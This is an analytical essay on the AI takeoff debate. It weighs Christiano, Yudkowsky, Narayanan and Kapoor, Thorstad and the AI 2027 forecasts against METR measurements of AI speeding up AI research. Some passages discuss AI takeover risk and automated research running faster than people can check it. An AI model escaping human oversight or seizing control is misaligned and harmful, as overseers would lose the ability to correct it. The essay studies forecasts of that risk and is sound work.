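A slightly worse system can therefore be much less useful, and Christiano's argument can fail when there is a threshold like this. But people can use the same formula to see the threshold coming if they take measurements. The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor in 1942 counted neutrons as they added each layer, saw the count rise, and predicted when the reaction would sustain itself. People who track how much each AI model speeds up work on the next one are trying to do something similar.

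Yudkowsky also objected to Christiano's claim that a gradual takeoff means AI has a large impact sooner. He called this disingenuous, because people who expected gradual progress usually expected that impact to come later than he did.

That no longer describes Christiano, who said in a November 2026 interview that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

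Paul Christiano's main short-term worry is that AI companies are automating their own research, which would rapidly increase the quality and amount of work going into the next models. He made the same point in a lecture series in Toronto, according to Nichols (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing "very little chance" that the transition will look smooth. Mowshowitz adds that, apart from the timing, this is close to what Christiano might have said in 2016.

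If things do move that fast, Christiano's test could classify a gradual takeoff as sudden. World output grows by only about 13% in four years at the current rate. If superintelligence arrived in late 2027 and output doubled within the following year, no four-year doubling would have come first. The takeoff would then count as sudden under the test, even if each model had been only somewhat better than the last. Output might also take much longer to double, because superintelligent AI would still need factories and power stations. The test was a reasonable way to measure how much the world would notice, but it can give the wrong answer about whether AI itself improved suddenly.

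Garfinkel, who distinguished the sudden emergence of advanced AI from an explosive aftermath, thought sudden emergence was the less likely of the two. Most technologies improve in many small steps, and he found the classic arguments that AI would be an exception weaker than their supporters thought.

AI progress sped up in 2025, but without any very large jumps. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen fairly good reasons to expect very fast progress that year, since companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning and training models much larger than GPT-4. On METR's tests, the length of task that models could complete doubled about every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically, which made progress around 50% faster. This record makes a jump from the same line of models less likely, but it is almost no evidence about a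 method that nobody has found yet.

### Two arguments for slower change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect it to change the world a great deal, but over decades, because researchers first have to find new methods, companies then have to turn them into products, and everyone else then has to reorganize their work around those products. Factories took about forty years to get most of the benefit from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Where mistakes are dangerous, as with self-driving cars, developers have to gather safety evidence slowly in the real world.

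They also doubt that AI will far surpass people at most kinds of thinking. They point out that people already use tools to get past their biological limits, and argue that few real tasks are like chess, where human weaknesses matter so much. For example, they predicted that AI would not forecast world events much better than trained people. They gave no probability for superintelligence, and have argued elsewhere that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy.

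This is a good argument against sudden effects on the whole economy. It is weaker against sudden growth in what AI can do, because an AI company can give a new model to its own researchers the day it is ready, without waiting for hospitals and banks to change. The mathematical results of 2026 also added mathematics to the fields in which AI can outdo the best people, though Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that success in proofs, as in chess, is clear-cut.

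Many people who use AI at work see nothing dramatic. One commenter told Dwarkesh Patel that he used it all day and did not see what Patel was describing. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness in real jobs, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that such forecasts combine claims about direction, speed and scale. Someone can therefore agree that AI will increasingly build AI and still doubt that the results will come within a few years.

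In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Vanderbilt University philosopher David Thorstad challenges the growth assumptions. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence and that its supporters haven't provided it. He argues that new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, that one slow step can hold back a whole process, and that physical limits eventually stop any growth.

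His best-known example is computer chips. By the 2010s, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But this example shows why harder ideas don't have to stop an explosion. Over those four decades, research effort doubled about four times while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. A loop in which AI does the research speeds up if that ratio is above one.

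Thorstad's better argument is that more transistors don't amount to more intelligence. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, programs have tended to improve by steady steps while the computing power behind them multiplied. Exponential growth in chips or software might therefore bring only steady growth in ability. This is a real gap in the case for an intelligence explosion, but steady steps can still add up to a large difference in ability. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91% against them, and a few such steps separate a club player from the world champion. If each doubling in chips or software took less time than the last, the steps in ability would also come faster and faster.

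Thorstad argues against explosive growth after advanced AI arrives. His arguments do not rule out a single discovery that suddenly produces advanced AI but leads to little further growth.

### When the rounds get very short

The AI 2027 team expects step-by-step development to become so fast that it may feel sudden. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if developers don't deliberately slow down. By this they mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

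METR's report on Anthropic changed their minds more than anything else. They took it to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, which was about five months ahead of their original scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their own model's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They then estimated the arrival of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

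| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July to September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit of each gain in model ability | July to December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

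The methods' agreement should count for less because they share assumptions and much of the same evidence from Anthropic. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers. When something happens despite a modeled probability below 4%, the model is probably flawed. Lifland and colleagues say this themselves and haven't yet identified the flaw.

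Some forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the new forecasts go somewhat too far. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and warns against any plan that works only if the crucial events happen that year.

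If the forecast is right, people would have built and tested a long series of nearly-as-good systems before advanced AI arrived, so its arrival wouldn't be a sudden emergence. But much of the benefit of iteration comes from having time to find out what went wrong, and AIs doing research at many times human speed could finish the next round before people understood the last one. Lifland and colleagues don't think companies are on track to make such AIs safe, so they want the industry to pause or greatly slow its work.

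### Is the dispute unprovable?

In *Design, Implement and Verify*, rwallace described an earlier argument about how hard it would be to build AGI, in which neither side convinced the other. He had come to think the question was unprovable, because people with the same data would reach different answers depending on their intuitions. He proposed looking for actions worth taking whichever side was right.

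He was right that intuition matters, but it matters less as evidence comes in. If one person gives an idea a 50% chance and another gives it 1%, evidence that is ten times as likely if the idea is true as if it is false should move the first person to about 91% and the second to about 9%. Another independent piece of evidence of the same strength should move them to about 99% and 50%, so they would still disagree, but the second person could no longer dismiss the idea.

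The prediction rwallace made about blind search is an example. If AGI were as hard as he believed, enormous neural networks should have produced nothing remarkable, but they have. That doesn't establish that brute force leads all the way to advanced AI, but it is strong evidence against the kind of difficulty he had in mind.

Measurements have changed other people's forecasts as well. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he thought one would probably arrive in 2027. He and Erdil still disagree, but they told Patel that the difference between 20% and more than 50% was not huge, and that a serious plan was needed in either case.

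The claim holds up much better against Byrnes's scenario. He expects the new method to look unimpressive until shortly before it overtakes everything, so another year of smooth progress in language models is about as likely if he is right as if he is wrong, and is little evidence either way. Language models could refute his central premise by reaching superintelligence, and in 2025 he expected people to find out "quite soon" whether they would. The tests that might show how close they are have become less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure.
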